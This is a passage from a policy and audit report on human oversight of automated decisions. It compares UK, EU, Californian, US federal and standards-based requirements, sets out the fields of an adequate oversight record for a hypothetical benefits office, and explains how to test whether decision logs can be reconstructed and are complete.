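The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organisation acts on it. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. This is in tension with Baum and Laux's argument that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than someone who approves every case. If a British benefits office sent its letters by default and had one expert watching for errors, the decision in every letter she let through unread would still be automated. The arrangement might be good oversight and might satisfy the AI Act, but the office would owe those claimants the statutory safeguards.

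The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision and determines whether it is solely automated, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. A review on request, however thorough, does not turn an automated decision into a human one. The organisation must act on the request within one month, or three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. The reviewer needs access to all the relevant data the system used and must be able to change the result.

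The ICO expects a record of how the person was involved in the original decision and another of how a reviewer reconsidered it. For automated decisions, it also expects systems to produce an audit trail of the key decision points or the factors considered at them. The guidance says "should" for these expectations and reserves "must" for legal requirements. An auditor can report a missing review record as a departure from the guidance and as a weakness in the evidence that the review was meaningful, but Article 22A does not require one.

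ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, is more specific about what to record. It proposes a log of every override with the reason for it, and a log of review decisions that includes what the reviewers considered. On a natural reading, the second log would also cover claims where a caseworker agreed with the model, so the benefits office would have some record of them. The toolkit also calls for manageable caseloads and reviewers who are independent enough to influence senior managers.

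Both 2026 guidance pages are drafts. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the previous version stays available until the ICO finalises the new one, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also in preparation. Ministers can specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

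Failures of this test seem to be common. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many employers told the regulator that their recruitment tools merely supported decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. Part of the problem is identifying which step is the decision. If a tool discards 900 of 1,000 applications and a manager carefully interviews some of the remaining hundred, no person has been meaningfully involved in rejecting the 900. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point.

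A decision that passes the test must still meet other duties. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that automated decisions must also comply with equality and administrative law. A British benefits office must consider relevant information and must not hand over the whole decision, whether or not Article 22A applies.

### California's definition of human involvement

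California's privacy regulator has rules for automated decision-making technology, which they define partly by whether humans are involved in decisions. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* quotes the definition as technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

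The law firm Kegler Brown sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

All three conditions must hold. A loan officer who understands a credit score and may overrule it, but never opens the applicant's file, fails the second condition if the file contains relevant information. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

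California approved the rules on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. Businesses that already use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on its use, according to the National Law Review. Those that start using it for such decisions after that date must comply from their first use.

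A business covered by the rules must give notice before using the technology, let consumers opt out, and explain its use on request. According to an earlier article in the National Law Review, the explanation includes how the business used the output to reach its decision about that consumer. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. As in the UK, such an appeal does not make the original decision a human one.

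A business that meets the three conditions is exempt from these requirements, and the rules do not require it to keep a record showing that it met them. A false claim of human involvement is therefore hard to detect. Consumers receive no notice of automated decision-making, so they have little reason to question the review, and if they do, the business may have no document to support its answer. The final rules also removed a provision on evaluating the need for human involvement from the required risk assessments, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

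Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed the narrowing of the rules, predicts in *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* that companies will claim human control when a person merely signs off on hundreds of automated decisions a day. The group is too pessimistic about the wording of the test, because a signature alone fails the requirement to review and analyse. Its worry about enforcement is more justified, because an investigator may find only a signature.

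### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually cited as memorandum M-25-21, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies. It gave them 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that their high-impact uses of AI met a list of minimum practices. Agencies must safely stop any use that does not comply.

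Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health, or access to critical government services. An agency can classify a use as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so a federal benefits agency could not avoid the minimum practices simply because caseworkers review its decisions. A company in California can avoid that state's requirements through human review, if the reviews are real.

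An agency might argue that the model's score is not the "principal basis" for a decision because its staff also consider other things. If the use is on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact categories, an official must submit that conclusion in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. An auditor can then check that claim against how staff actually use the score.

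Several of the minimum practices concern oversight. Agencies must assess the people who operate the AI and give them training specific to the system. They must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. They must also, "when appropriate", give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must record the reasons, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

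The required paperwork mostly concerns the system as a whole. Each impact assessment must include the signature of the person who accepts the risk and comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system. An auditor can learn who approved the system, but the minimum practices do not require an agency to record who reviewed a particular claim or why that person agreed with the output. Vought also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it to demand such a record.

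### Clinicians' review of insurers' denials

Some US states require a clinician's own judgement before a health insurer refuses care. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The requirement covers claims for payment and prior authorisations, which are requests for the insurer's approval before treatment. The medical director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

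The enacted text does not need to mention AI to cover it, because the sources it refers to include a model's recommendation, as well as a nurse's summary or an outside contractor's advice. The word "individually" is aimed at batch approvals. A medical director who signed a list of 50 denials without opening the files would break the rule even if all 50 were medically correct. However, the act does not specify what records the insurer must keep to show that the review took place.

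California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the state regulator must be able to inspect it.

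The section of California's Health and Safety Code that SB 1120 amended also contains an older rule on denial letters. The insurer must give the clinical reasons for the denial, and its letter to the treating provider must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. This is a useful check on whether the review was genuine, because a doctor who disagrees can call the person who supposedly judged the case. It doesn't fully prove this, since an insurer can attach a clinician's name and a standard paragraph to a decision the clinician barely looked at.

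### What a certificate or a claim of alignment proves

Organisations often cite a voluntary framework when asked about oversight. One such framework is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for management systems covering the AI that an organisation develops or uses. Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to keep event logs while an AI system is in use, and to decide at which other stages of the system's life to keep them. The accompanying guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and outputs outside the intended range.

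An organisation does not have to adopt every control in the standard's annex. It compares them with the controls it has chosen to treat its own risks, then records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it has adopted and why it has left others out. A certified supplier might therefore have excluded event logging, although it would struggle to justify doing so for a live system.

A certificate shows that a certification body audited the management system, within a stated scope, and found it met the standard. The auditors work from samples, so they may have examined the logs of one product and not another. In the terms used for financial controls, the certificate is fairly good evidence of the stated control and some evidence of the operated one. It does not establish that the benefits model's logs are complete or that any caseworker reviewed a flag. Before relying on the supplier's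 certificate, the office should ask for its scope, the entry for A.6.2.8 in the statement of applicability, and a log export from the model the office uses.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, has no certificate. It is a list of outcomes that organisations can choose to pursue, and three of them bear directly on oversight:

- **Govern 3.2:** policies define and differentiate the roles and responsibilities of people who work with or oversee AI systems.
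- **Map 3.5:** the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight.
- **Manage 2.4:** the organisation has mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use.

NIST does not check whether organisations achieve these outcomes, so a claim of alignment is only the organisation's description of itself. An examiner can still ask for the documents that the claim implies exist. Under Map 3.5, the benefits office could produce its rule that a caseworker reviews each flag. But if it had never examined whether 2.4 minutes is long enough for the review, it would have defined and documented the process without properly assessing it.

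Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers, which build the most advanced AI models, to undergo independent audits starting in 2028.

### Five questions across the frameworks

No framework in the table below has a "yes" for all five questions. All of them address, in some form, the reviewer's power to change or stop an output, but most have no rule on recording reasons, and only the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping system logs. "Silent" means that the framework has no rule on the point. Another law may have one, and an organisation may still need the record to prove that it complied.

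| Framework | Must events be logged? | Must the reviewer be identified? | Must reasons be recorded? | Must the reviewer have power to change the result? | How long must records be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Only for certain biometric identification systems | Silent | Yes | Automatic logs: at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes, for the involvement to count (guidelines) | No fixed period; personal data no longer than necessary |
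| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Law silent; draft guidance expects an audit trail for automated decisions | Silent | Law silent; the ICO's toolkit expects reasons for overrides and a log of what reviewers considered | Yes, for the involvement to count (draft guidance) | No fixed period; personal data no longer than necessary |
| California rules on automated decisions | Silent | Silent | Silent on reviews | Yes, for the involvement to count | Silent on reviews; consumer requests and responses: 24 months |
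| OMB M-25-21 | Silent; traceability in monitoring "where possible" | Silent on case reviewers; the person accepting the system's risk must sign | Silent on case reviews | Human intervention required, suited to the use | Silent |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Silent | By role: the medical director | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| California SB 1120 and the section it amended | Silent; the tool must be open to inspection | Yes, by name to the treating provider | Yes, in the denial letter | Yes; only the clinician may decide | Silent |
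| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, at least during use, unless the organisation justifies an exclusion | Silent | Silent | Guidance only | Guidance only: as long as the system's intended use requires, within the organisation's own policy |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Silent | Roles only | Silent | Voluntary outcome: means to supersede or deactivate the system | Silent |

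## What an adequate oversight record contains

Most of these frameworks do not prescribe the contents of an oversight record, so an organisation has to work them out from what it may need to prove. Even basic facts can be contested, as in Uber's latest dispute in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts, as Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, the authority found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replies that it never automated permanent deactivations. A record of who decided each case, and on what basis, would do much to settle the dispute.

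### The eight fields

An oversight record for one decision needs eight kinds of information. In the table, "inferred" means that none of the laws discussed so far names the field, but the organisation will probably need it as proof.

| Field | Question it answers | Does a law prescribe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Which decision is this, and when did the system produce its output? | Start and end of each use, for certain biometric identification systems; otherwise inferred |
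| Model version and configuration | Exactly which system produced the output? | Inferred |
| Input and output | What data did the system use, and what did it recommend? | Inputs that led to a match, for the same biometric systems; otherwise inferred |
| What the reviewer could see | What could the reviewer base a judgement on? | Inferred |
| Reviewer and authority | Who reviewed the output, and could that person change it? | Identity, for the same biometric systems and for California insurers' denials; authority inferred |
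| Times of opening and decision | How long did the reviewer have the case open? | Inferred |
| Decision and reasons | What did the reviewer decide, and why? | Clinical reasons, in California insurers' denial letters; otherwise inferred |
| What happened next | Did the decision take effect, and did anyone later reverse it? | Inferred |

None of these laws requires any of the eight fields for the benefits office. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists "mandatory" log fields that include the operator's identity and risk flags. The list is sensible, but Article 12 does not make those fields mandatory for the office's log. The UK regulator's guidance on recording reasons may gain weight, because courts will have to take its planned statutory code into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An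 AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

The office needs a record for each case because the quality of review can vary within one process. ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes employers whose hiring managers consider successful candidates' profiles and answers but reject low-scoring candidates with a click. A general statement that managers review applications would be false for many of the rejected candidates. (The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

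A version number may not be enough to identify the system. If the office lowers the score at which the model flags a claim from 0.70 to 0.60, the model flags more claims but its version number stays the same. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording automated decisions that includes a hash of the active configuration, a short code computed from the settings. If anyone alters the settings, the code changes. A provider that builds on another company's model may not have all the information it needs about that model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) warns that this dependence can leave the provider without enough evidence and make the system harder for the deployer to oversee.

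The record should contain the input values the model used at the time. A link to the claimant's current file is a poor substitute, since someone may have corrected her income since then. Even a perfect record of inputs and outputs doesn't show how a neural network got from one to the other. Solozobov accepts this, and for such models the format records what the system was authorized to do, not the alternatives it considered.

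The record should have a separate field for what the reviewer could see, because this often differs from the model's input. The model might use a year of bank data while the caseworker sees a one-line summary. For most purposes, it is enough to list the documents on the screen and which of them the caseworker opened.

Logs that identify only an organisation cannot show who reviewed a case. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm whose new logging system recorded which customer organisation was using its AI but not which person. Knowing who reviewed each case also lets an office find and recheck the other cases of a reviewer who has made mistakes, as the ICO's audit toolkit recommends. The record of what a reviewer was authorised to do needs a date, because a caseworker who can reject flags today may not have been able to in March.

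A record can easily omit the time when the reviewer opened the case. Solozobov's format has a field for the time between the system's output and a human override, but that includes the time the case spent waiting to be opened. If the model flags a claim at 09:00, and a caseworker opens it at 14:00 and overrides the flag at 14:06, the field shows just over five hours for a six-minute review.

The same format requires every entry to state whether a human overrode the system, but it requires the reviewer's identity and reasons only if there was an override or if the entry is itself a human decision. An entry for a flag that a caseworker confirmed could therefore pass validation without her identity or reasons. The office could avoid this by logging her confirmation as a separate human decision linked to the model's output.

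Later events, such as an appeal, belong in linked entries so that nobody has to edit the original record. These events can also reveal a fault in the model. The ICO's draft guidance suggests that if reviewers regularly change automated decisions that people challenge, the system may have a problem.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when an AI agent carries out several steps by itself, no single log holds the whole decision. Oversight records for agents therefore need additional fields.

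### Janssen's evidentiary-adequacy criterion

A record with many fields can still fail to settle a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for telling when a record will fail in this way. The criterion applies to yes-or-no findings about specific events and how they relate, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment, but not to judgements about a system's general behaviour, such as whether it is fair.

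Janssen puts these questions in a standard form: did an event of type X, in legal category C, stand in relation R to an event of type Y? A record can answer the question only if it contains both of these, explicitly or in an equivalent form:

- the legal category of the events
- the relation between them, for example that one derived from the other, or that someone's authority was valid at the time

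A record E determines a finding D if some procedure f exists such that f(E) gives the correct value of D in every case the question covers. If two situations produce the same E, but D is true in one and false in the other, no such f can exist, because any procedure would give the same answer for both.

One of Janssen's examples is the question "Was a human able to intervene?" In the benefits office, a bare action log for 3 March 2026 might contain three entries:

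- 09:14: model flags case 20417
- 14:09: account 17 confirms the flag
- 17:00: system sends the letter

The log does not show whether a human was able to intervene. It would be the same if account 17 belonged to a caseworker who could have rejected the flag and so stopped the letter, to a script that confirms flags in bulk while nobody watches, or to a temporary worker whose screen offers only "confirm".

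The record does not give the legal category of whoever was using the account, which could be a person the office had assigned to oversight or a piece of software. It must also show that the person had authority to stop the letter that day and a usable period before 17:00 in which to do so. Janssen calls this period the intervention window.

The office doesn't have to add all this to every log entry. A dated staff list and the access settings for 3 March could supply the same facts, provided an auditor can link them to the case.

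Someone still has to judge whether a window was "usable", because log entries alone cannot show this. In case 20417, the recorded window lasted nearly eight hours, from 09:14 to 17:00, but with an average of 2.4 minutes per flag, the caseworker may not have been able to use it.

An adequate record must meet the criterion, but meeting it is not enough. The office could record authority that the caseworker never had, leave out awkward cases or give the job to someone incompetent, and the record would still have the right structure. Janssen argues only that such a record is legible, and a legible record can be false. Showing that the caseworker could intervene also does not prove that they judged the claim.

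The criterion is more useful as a check before a system goes live, when the office can still ask which questions a claimant or court might raise and whether two different answers would leave identical records. It can seem obvious, since nobody can extract a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if the records organisations already keep include the categories and relations.

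Janssen has planned an experiment with three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection, AI assurance and audit. All three would answer the same questions about the same cases, and could answer "cannot determine". One panel would get a bare action log, another the log with relations added, and the third the log with both relations and legal categories. If the panel with the bare log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the fullest record, the criterion would be false or trivial.

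As of July 2026, Janssen had not recruited the panels, so only argument supports the criterion. The experiment could not show how often real organisations' logs are inadequate, because the researchers would prepare all three kinds of record themselves.

Janssen does not claim that the AI Act requires records of this kind. A bare log may satisfy Article 12 but provide no evidence that the human oversight Article 14 requires was possible.

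### The interaction-trace proposal

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, offers a bolder reading of Article 12. It argues that when people and a high-risk system work together, logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors are not enough to comply with the article. It attributes many serious failures to how people and AI share the work. For instance, a model's output might be reasonable given the information it had, but cause harm because two caseworkers each assumed the other had checked it. The paper's name for the missing information is the "interaction-trace gap".

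It proposes a minimum record with six elements, which might look like this in the benefits office:

| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The caseworker passes the case to a team leader |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The rulebook treats the flag as advice; staff treat it as the decision |
| Oversight checkpoints | The caseworker has to check the bank statements before confirming, and does so |
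| Repair episodes | The caseworker notices that the model has counted a loan repayment as income, and corrects it |
| Grounding signals | The caseworker checks that the model's "income" means the same as the benefit rules' "income" |
| Final decision ownership | A named person answers for stopping the payments |

The paper applies its schema to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about fares.

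The paper probably overstates what Article 12 requires. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the article's three purposes as concerning the system as a whole, which leaves little room for a compulsory record of each interaction. But one of those purposes is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk. If caseworkers' habit of deferring to the model creates such a situation, the events that reveal it are arguably relevant. Article 12 does not yet apply and there is no harmonised standard on logging, so it is hard to know which reading will prevail. The proposal is easier to defend as a way to prove oversight under Articles 14 and 26, or human involvement under data protection law.

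Some of the six elements are also much easier to log than others. Software can record that a case moved to a team leader, but someone has to infer the model's observed role from many cases. That role therefore belongs in a periodic report, not in one claimant's record.

### Two records of one case

Suppose the benefits office kept only this record of case 20417:

> J. Novak, 3 March 2026, 14:09, approved.

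Some recommended records of human approval contain little more than basic details of the decision and who made it. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging tool whose review step records the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments, and presents this as putting Article 14 into practice. The tool separately logs the model and hashes of its input and output. A software security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

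A fuller record of the same case could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 20417; model flagged the claim on 3 March 2026 at 09:14 |
| Model version and configuration | Version 3.2; flags claims that score 0.70 or more |
| Input and output | Declared income: none. Bank deposits: €640 in January and €640 in February. Score: 0.81. Recommendation: stop payment |
| What the reviewer could see | Score, both deposits and the claim form; bank statements behind a link, which the reviewer opened at 14:04 |
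| Reviewer and authority | Caseworker 17, with training on this version; could confirm, reject or refer the flag; a rejection would have stopped the letter |
| Times of opening and decision | Opened at 14:03; decided at 14:09 |
| Decision and reasons | Flag confirmed. "Both deposits come from the same person. The claim form lists no other income. No explanation on file." |
| What happened next | Letter left at 17:00, after which nobody could recall it. Claimant appealed on 20 March. Office restored her payments on 2 April, after finding her letter of 10 February, which explained that the deposits repaid a loan |

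Novak's decision was wrong, but the fuller record is still adequate because "No explanation on file" is a specific claim that an investigator can check. The claimant's letter was in the office's correspondence system, which the review screen doesn't display, so the caseworker could not have seen it on that screen. The office can now fix the screen and look for other claimants whose letters went unread. With only the short record, it might just blame Novak.

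Several questions have an answer only in the fuller record:

- Did Novak approve the model's recommendation or the claimant's payments?
- Which version of the model flagged the claim, and at what threshold?
- What data led to the score?
- Did Novak open the bank statements?
- Could Novak have stopped the letter, and until when?
- How long was the case open?
- Why did Novak agree with the model?
- Why was the decision wrong, and did the office put it right?

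Even the fuller record doesn't prove that Novak read the statements after opening them.

### What fuller records cost

The fuller record creates a second copy of a claimant's bank deposit details, which more people might see. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose private records and workers' actions to developers and auditors who have no need of them. It proposes limiting what the logs may be used for, restricting access by role, setting retention periods and providing a way to extract the minimum evidence for a dispute. In the benefits office, a developer investigating a fault could see versions and error codes without names, while an appeals officer could open only the case under appeal.

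These restrictions must still allow regulators access. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that Article 21(2) of the AI Act, which will apply from December 2027, requires providers to give a competent authority, on a reasoned request, access to the automatic logs under their control. That duty covers the model's logs but would not obviously cover a caseworker's typed reasons.

Solozobov recommends storing a hash of any input that contains personal data, instead of the input itself. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that a bank statement is the one the model used, but can't recover the statement from it. The method therefore works only if the original is kept elsewhere for as long as anyone may need it.

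Fuller records also let managers monitor caseworkers. A manager could use the opening and decision times to rank them by speed, which would encourage the hasty reviews that the record is supposed to expose. The firm in *Engaged AI Governance* would have to change its login and logging systems to identify individual overseers, and the paper notes that doing so could conflict with data privacy.

Solozobov proposes protecting reviewers by replacing their names with pseudonyms. This gives little protection in an office with eight caseworkers, because anyone with the rota could probably work out who each pseudonym refers to. A rule against using review times to set pay or targets would protect reviewers better, as long as the office can still investigate a reviewer whose work causes concern.

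Storing full records costs little at this scale. If each record took up two megabytes, a quarter's 12,000 records would need 24 gigabytes. The firm in *Engaged AI Governance* set up its logging system in about 32 person-hours, although the system met only some of the requirements.

If writing reasons took caseworkers 30 seconds per case, it would use 100 of the office's 480 review hours and reduce the average time for judging a flag from 2.4 minutes to 1.9. An office that makes a reasons box compulsory without adding hours may therefore improve its records but make its reviews worse.

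Under that pressure, caseworkers are likely to write whatever satisfies the form. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* explains that the UK has dropped one such requirement, so law enforcement agencies no longer have to log why their staff consulted or disclosed personal data in automated systems. An officer who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity would probably not have recorded that as the reason. Agencies must still log the date and time, according to Forbes Solicitors' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

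Reasons for a decision are more useful than reasons for looking at a file, because someone can compare them with the evidence. One sentence is enough if it names the document and the deciding fact, which an investigator can then check. A drop-down option such as "undeclared income" is too general, because it would fit thousands of cases.

Solozobov limits the cost mainly by keeping fuller records for riskier cases. Every decision gets a lightweight record, decisions that cross a set threshold also get some context, and high-stakes decisions get the full record. The lightweight record need only include the output and the time, not the inputs or the model's identity, so it would be far too limited for a claimant who loses her income. The benefits office could reasonably keep full records for all 12,000 flagged cases and lightweight ones for claims the model scanned but did not flag. The weakness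 of any such scheme is that someone has to rate the risk before the harm occurs, so a case rated too low will have too little on record when an investigator examines it.

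## Testing whether decisions can be reconstructed and logs are complete

An organisation can find gaps in its records before an investigator does by trying to reconstruct one of its own past decisions. It can then run checks that cover many cases at once, testing whether the logs include every case, whether anyone could have altered them, and whether they are kept long enough.

### The reconstruction test

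Bouzoukas, writing in The Regulatory Review, calls this exercise a proof drill. Someone picks a case and sets a deadline, and a team from several departments assembles a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from end to end. A good oversight record should already supply the input, model version, output, review and outcome. The file also needs:

- the instructions the system was running under, and the approval for any material change to the system
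- the source of the inputs that shaped the outcome
- the name of the person responsible for review and escalation
- monitoring figures for the period, and the reasons for any later changes

The file has to show the information as it stood on the day of the decision. If the model flagged a claim in February, the file should contain the income figure and threshold used then. Someone who never handled the case should assemble it, because a caseworker who remembers the claimant will fill gaps in the records from memory.

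The examiner should choose the case, since the office would probably choose a tidy one. Bouzoukas suggests a recent case, but an older one is a harder test, especially if the supplier has since updated the model. It makes sense to try one of each.

Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour deadline and adjusting it to the risk. A short deadline makes it harder to write the missing explanations afterwards. He treats a failed drill as a sign of a weak control that somebody has to repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing. A failure often has a cause that affects many of the other 11,999 cases in the quarter, while one success is little evidence about them.

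These are the usual causes:

- **Overwritten versions.** The supplier updates the model in place, and the settings file holds only the current threshold. The office can find out what the model would do with the claim today but not why it flagged the claim in February. *ComplianceAtlas* has a separate category for logs that lack the version information needed to reproduce a result.
- **No shared identifier.** The model log uses a claim number, the review screen a task number and the letter system a postal reference. Staff then match records by name and date, which fails when the model flags the same person twice in a week.
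- **Lost records.** In an invented example from Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a storage migration destroys an hour of a server's log. An email from that hour also lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, so nobody can establish whether a person had approved it.
- **Records held by a vendor.** The supplier has the log, and the contract sets no time for producing it.

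Even a helpful vendor may supply only some of the records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that a log operator can return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten will pass every cryptographic check. The office should therefore ask for a full export of the period and search it itself, rather than ask the vendor to look up one case.

### Matching logs against a ledger

An audit log can omit events and still look normal. According to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, users could reportedly have Microsoft's AI assistant open and summarise files without leaving an entry in the audit log. The security researcher Zack Korman told Microsoft, which reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive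 Files* (2025) reports no direct harm, but a company that had searched its log to see who had read a confidential file could have got a wrong answer.

An examiner can find missing log entries by comparing the log with a record kept for another purpose. At the benefits office, this record is the case ledger, which staff need to close cases. The examiner searches each log for every case number in the ledger and counts distinct case numbers rather than lines, because duplicate entries can hide missing ones.

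| Log | Cases in the ledger | Cases with a matching entry | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model log | 12,000 | 11,640 | 360 | 3% |
| Review log | 12,000 | 11,400 | 600 | 5% |

The totals show only that between 600 and 960 cases lack at least one entry, depending on how many of the 360 are also among the 600. Finding the exact number requires a list of the case numbers.

The comparison should also run the other way, from the logs to the ledger. Some log entries will have no matching closed case because the case is still open. Others may come from tests run on live data or from cases removed from the ledger.

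A missing review entry does not prove that nobody reviewed the claim. Zhao would call it undecidable whether that claim was reviewed, and would report the missing record as a separate finding. An auditor should therefore write that the office cannot show a review in 600 cases, not that it skipped 600 reviews. Whether the 11,400 recorded reviews were real has to be checked separately.

One letter sent without a review is enough to refute the office's claim that a caseworker reviews every flag, provided the review log can be shown to be complete for that period. Supporting the claim is harder, because the office needs evidence covering every case, including some assurance that no case is missing from both the log and the ledger.

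That assurance depends on which software writes the ledger. If the same software creates the ledger entry and the log entry in one step, a crash can remove both, and the two will still match. It would be better to compare the log with the payment system, which has its own record of every payment that stopped.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on AI coding agents. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, normally writes the only record of what the agent did. The researchers audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and of the processes the harness started.

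Without any tampering, the saved record omitted actions the model had requested in 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. The harness had blocked these actions without recording the request or the block, and nothing in the record indicated a gap.

The researchers also altered copies of the records by removing, changing or inventing one item in each. The two-way comparison, using rules fixed in advance, detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. A panel of people reading carefully was much less reliable, identifying 37% of a separate set of 115 altered copies and also suspecting 10% of the clean originals.

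The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so the figures may not carry over to a benefits system. The false alarms in an earlier round are probably a better guide to what an office should expect at first. In that round, the comparison allowed only for exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and it flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless difference in how harnesses handle a run's last output. Some of the benefits office's 360 missing entries might likewise seem missing only because one system stores case numbers with a leading zero.

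### Whether the missing cases form a pattern

Once the false gaps are gone, the examiner should look at which cases are missing. If the office loses 5% of its review entries at random, a day with 200 cases will be missing about ten entries on average. The standard deviation, the usual spread around that average, is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about three. Chance could plausibly explain 16 missing entries in a day, but not 60.

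The date of the missing entries is the easiest thing to check. Suppose 340 of the 360 missing model entries fall on the two days after an update. On those days the log lacks model entries for 340 of 400 cases, or 85%, compared with 20 of 11,600, or less than 0.2%, on the other 58 days. The office would be looking for a single fault with a known start and end, and the supplier may still hold a copy of the lost entries.

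A larger organisation would compare the number of missing review entries across its local offices, one of which may run older software. The benefits office can compare its eight caseworkers. If each handles 1,500 cases, each would be expected to have about 75 missing entries, so a caseworker with 200 needs an explanation. She may be closing cases from a screen that doesn't write to the log. The office has to use the ledger to find out who was assigned each case, because the missing log entry would have named the caseworker.

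Missing entries are most serious when they are more common among cases with a particular outcome. Suppose 5% of all cases lack a review entry, but 20% of claims where the office later restored the payments do. A random technical fault would not affect the office's mistakes more often than its other decisions. Perhaps nobody reviewed those claims, or someone deleted the entries after the appeal. A more innocent explanation is that the appeals team may move files to another system and the entries go with them.

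The examiner should choose these comparisons before looking at the data, since someone who tries enough groupings will find a pattern by chance. Even if the missing records are spread evenly, there may still be a fault, such as a system that drops one message in twenty all year. Whatever the cause, the affected claimants have no record of a review.

### Sampling when nobody can match every case

A computer can match 12,000 case numbers in seconds, but a person has to compare the income the model extracted with the claimant's scanned documents, and may have time for only a few hundred cases. The examiner therefore has to draw a random sample and decide how large it must be.

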